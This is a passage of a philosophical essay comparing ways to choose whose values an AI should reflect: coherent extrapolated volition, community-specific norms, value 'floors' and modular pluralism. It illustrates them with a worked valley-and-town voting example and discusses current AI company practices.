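This reply is weaker because Yudkowsky's essay lets the system try more than one reasonable definition of what humanity "wants", for example by extrapolating further, until it finds one that produces agreement. It could therefore reject a definition under which believers kept their faith in favour of one under which everybody lost it. He allows only a few attempts and wants someone to check the answer, but the search would still be biased towards definitions that produce agreement.

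Leibo and colleagues would ask how people who disagree can live together, rather than what everyone would value. Building on their 2024 theory of appropriateness, they want AI systems to learn what is acceptable in each setting, as a person learns how to behave in a library or a casino. A company could train a general model with basic safety limits, and communities could then adapt it to their own norms. Several overlapping authorities, from users to regulators, would share control, and the system would keep learning from people's approval and disapproval.

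This approach protects customs that nobody can justify. Leibo and colleagues argue that people usually can't tell which of their rules are essential to cooperation and which are arbitrary, because breaking either kind brings the same disapproval. An AI that kept only the rules people could justify might discard an essential one.

But an AI that learns from a community's current reactions will also learn the community's mistakes. Leibo and colleagues partly reject the distinction between fact and opinion because standards of evidence also vary between cultures. Those standards do vary, but badly prepared manioc contains cyanide whatever a village counts as evidence. Idealized reflection would at least correct the belief that it is safe to eat.

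### A valley and a town

A small example shows who gains and loses from each choice of base. In a valley of 30 people, custom requires everyone to keep silent for one day each autumn to honour the dead, and even one person talking spoils it. Twenty-four of them want the silence to bind the whole valley, and six want to be free to talk. Another 70 people live in a nearby town and think everyone should choose for themselves. We assume for now that ideal reflection changes nobody's mind.

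If an AI pools the views of all 100 people and follows the majority, the believers are outvoted 76 to 24. The AI then protects anyone who talks, which ends the silence.

CEV would also count how strongly people care. Yudkowsky gives no formula, so these weights are only an illustration. Let each townsperson's view count for 1, since the silence hardly affects them, and each valley person's for 5:

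- for a binding silence: 24 × 5 = 120
- against: (70 × 1) + (6 × 5) = 100

The believers are ahead, but agreement is far from strong, so the AI would probably leave the valley alone. The outcome would then depend on who already had power there. The 24 would get their way if they could fine or shame the six into silence, but otherwise someone would talk and the 24 would lose.

If each community has its own extrapolation base, the valley favours the silence by 24 to 6. This is the same 80 to 20 split that worried Yudkowsky, but in a much smaller group.

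| Base and rule | What the AI does | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 people, by majority | Protects anyone who talks | 24 believers |
| All 100 people, by strong agreement | Leaves the valley alone | The 24 or the six, depending on local power |
| Each community, by majority | Upholds the silence | Six dissenters |
| Each person separately | Lets each person choose | 24 believers |

Extrapolating each community separately disappoints the fewest people, which is also the usual argument for local self-government. But the number of people disappointed doesn't measure how much each of them loses. Six people can probably put up with one quiet day a year. If the sacred practice were instead that fathers choose their daughters' husbands, and the six were the daughters, the number would be the same but the case for upholding the practice would be much weaker.

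Reflection might change people's minds, and the choice of base would affect how, so whoever chooses the base partly chooses what the valley will value on reflection. Yudkowsky's formula imagines people growing up farther together. In a pooled base, the 24 believers would do so with 76 people who think the silence should be optional, and in a separate base with only the six dissenters. Suppose half the believers lose their conviction in the pooled base, and half the dissenters come to share it in the separate one. A binding silence would then have the support of 12 people out of 100 in the pooled base and 27 out of 30 in the separate one.

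### Limits on what a community may ask

The daughters show why most people would want some limit on what a community's AI may do. In the workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that AI shouldn't adopt whatever values a group holds. They point out that about 30 percent of adults worldwide think a proper upbringing requires physical punishment, and that majorities in several Muslim-majority countries support religious penalties that include death for leaving Islam.

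Kazeev and Phan propose a "floor" for every AI, which requires it to solve people's problems competently while staying accurate, honest and respectful of the rule of law. Communities could decide anything that doesn't violate the floor, such as manners or how much old people should rely on their families. Kazeev and Phan also think coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) gives too much authority to what people want. If idealized humanity approved of a kind lie, an AI following CEV might tell it, whereas their floor would forbid it.

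This floor would restrict some kinds of loyalty. In surveys in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine people in ten said it was common to get a job through *wasta*, or personal connections. Kazeev and Phan don't want AI to help with such favours, even where they are normal. Their AI would presumably also refuse to help a son hide his father's theft of a sheep, which Confucius considered upright.

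But the floor wouldn't clearly exclude the worst of their examples. A law against leaving Islam can be public, predictable and the same for everybody, and an AI could help enforce it without lying. Kazeev and Phan add that AI may refuse requests that are lawful but harmful, but then a judgment about harm, rather than the four parts of the floor, protects the apostate.

Their treatment of traditional values is also inconsistent. They count a disagreement as legitimate if neither side violates the floor and no external benchmark shows which side is right. Yet they defend excluding some values, such as views on gender roles, by saying that these have no external benchmark. By their own test, a community's AI could teach filial duty or respect for the flag, if it did so honestly.

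In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) are more willing to let communities shape their own AI. They work at several universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They want AI to help people flourish as well as avoid harm, and they think no central body can define flourishing for everyone. A village or a profession could write its norms into a module on top of a general model, and a parent could buy a package for home schooling. One existing design, Modular Pluralism, connects a general model to small models trained for particular communities, so developers can add a community without retraining the general model.

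Their main safeguard is that groups must be free to "fork and exit", which means to make their own version and leave. They would also favour values that leave room for liberty and pluralism. This protects the dissenters and the daughters better than Kazeev and Phan's floor, if individuals can leave as well as groups. But freedom to leave is itself a liberal value, so a community that regards leaving as betrayal could not live entirely by its own values under this rule. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that any choice of values for AI reflects some cultural standpoint, and that many people will find the result harmful.

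### What AI companies do now

AI companies do not yet extrapolate anyone's values in Yudkowsky's sense, but they do have to choose whose values to consult. Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as wanting ChatGPT to reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". This would pool people's current values without idealizing them. An average can also be something nobody wants. If 24 people in 100 want a full day of silence and the rest want none, the average is just under six hours.

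Another method is to ask people to write the principles themselves. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which about a thousand demographically representative people helped draft a constitution for a language model from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The model trained on it showed less social bias and performed as well as before on standard tests. This project also started from people's pooled views, with some discussion in place of ideal reflection.

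Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's own ethical judgment than on a list of prohibitions. Anthropic says the central aim of the section on ethics is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", including when it is unsure what is right. But people in different traditions disagree about which traits are virtues. A Lawfare article compares the constitution to Rawls's political liberalism, because it tells Claude to support democratic institutions and to present balanced views on contested questions. The article raises the question of how well this suits traditions that put family, community or harmony above individual autonomy. A woman who asks whether she may miss her father's funeral may want an answer from within her own tradition rather than a fair summary of several, though balance is a reasonable policy for an assistant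 that people of all traditions share.

Anthropic has also consulted dozens of religious scholars, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). The scholars signed nondisclosure agreements, and much of their discussions is confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how much influence each tradition had. Fortune reports an anthropologist's warning that using religion to teach AI can favour some traditions and distort others.

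Some evidence suggests that language models have a liberal bias. Laukkonen and colleagues cite two 2023 studies that found models' default answers over-represented the views of Western, liberal and educated people. They also cite a 2024 finding that the usual training for safety and helpfulness made models' answers less varied and less like the range of answers people give. These studies tested models that are now old and looked at opinions in general, so they are weak evidence about how current models represent loyalty, authority or sanctity.

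A more direct test would be to have a model fill in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as a typical conservative or devout person would, then compare its answers with those people's own. Graham and colleagues used this method to show that liberals underestimate how much conservatives care about suffering. A model with the same error would be bad at predicting what a devout woman would value after reflection, even if its designers had chosen the right base for extrapolation.

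### Boundaries, children and leavers

Giving each community its own base requires deciding who belongs to it, and whoever decides can determine the result. If the 24 believers define their community as the people who keep the silence, the six dissenters no longer belong to it and the valley is unanimous. If the town counts everybody as one community, the believers are a 24 percent minority. Extrapolation can't settle which boundary is right, because it needs a base before it can begin.

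Extrapolating from all humanity still requires deciding whose values to include. Yudkowsky would start with people alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. This gives the dead no say, although many traditions hold that the living owe them obedience or respect. Burke described society as a partnership that includes the dead and those not yet born, so he would not have thought that only people now alive matter.

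The result also changes when people leave. With 24 believers and six dissenters, 80 percent of the valley supports the silence. If three dissenters move to the town, support rises to 89 percent, and if all six move, it rises to 100 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. Counting people who left recently would correct for this, and they know the practice well. But they would then have a say over rules they no longer live under, and a community might reasonably object.

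Children can't leave at all. A valley child's extrapolated self will probably endorse the silence if an AI imagines her growing up among believers, but probably not if it imagines her growing up among all 100 people. Nothing about the child now shows which upbringing reveals her real values. A workable compromise would let her parents teach her their practice, provided she also learns about the alternatives and can leave when she grows up. Parents who think knowing the alternatives would corrupt her will reject this compromise.

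Many adults belong to several communities. A nurse might live in the valley, work in the town and belong to a trade union. Leibo and colleagues' approach handles much of this well, since the nurse's AI could follow the hospital's norms at work and the valley's at home. It helps less if a patient's family phones her during the silence, when both sets of norms apply at once. Extrapolating each community's values separately could also produce a different idealized version of her for each community and count her three times, whereas a worldwide base counts her once.

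### Values that make claims on outsiders

Communities often want outsiders to follow their norms. Leibo and colleagues mention environmental groups that seek laws binding everyone, and indigenous peoples who try to make developers respect their rules about land. The researchers would leave such conflicts to courts, legislatures and negotiation, which can produce a settlement that people accept without agreeing about values.

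In the valley, such a conflict might arise if the town wanted to build a road through the old burial ground. An AI representing only the valley would oppose the road, and one representing only the town would support it. Even if each represented its community perfectly, the conflict would remain. If they negotiated, the result would depend partly on what each side had to offer, and a town of 70 people can usually offer more than a valley of 30.

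Extrapolating each community's values separately suits loyalty better than sanctity. A patriot can accept that foreigners put their own countries first, so an AI that serves only his country may give him everything he wants. But a woman who believes a burial ground is holy thinks it is holy for outsiders too. If her AI treats digging there as wrong only for members of her community, it reduces a sacred duty to something like a club rule. Extrapolating from all humanity would count her belief as she means it, but she might well be outvoted.
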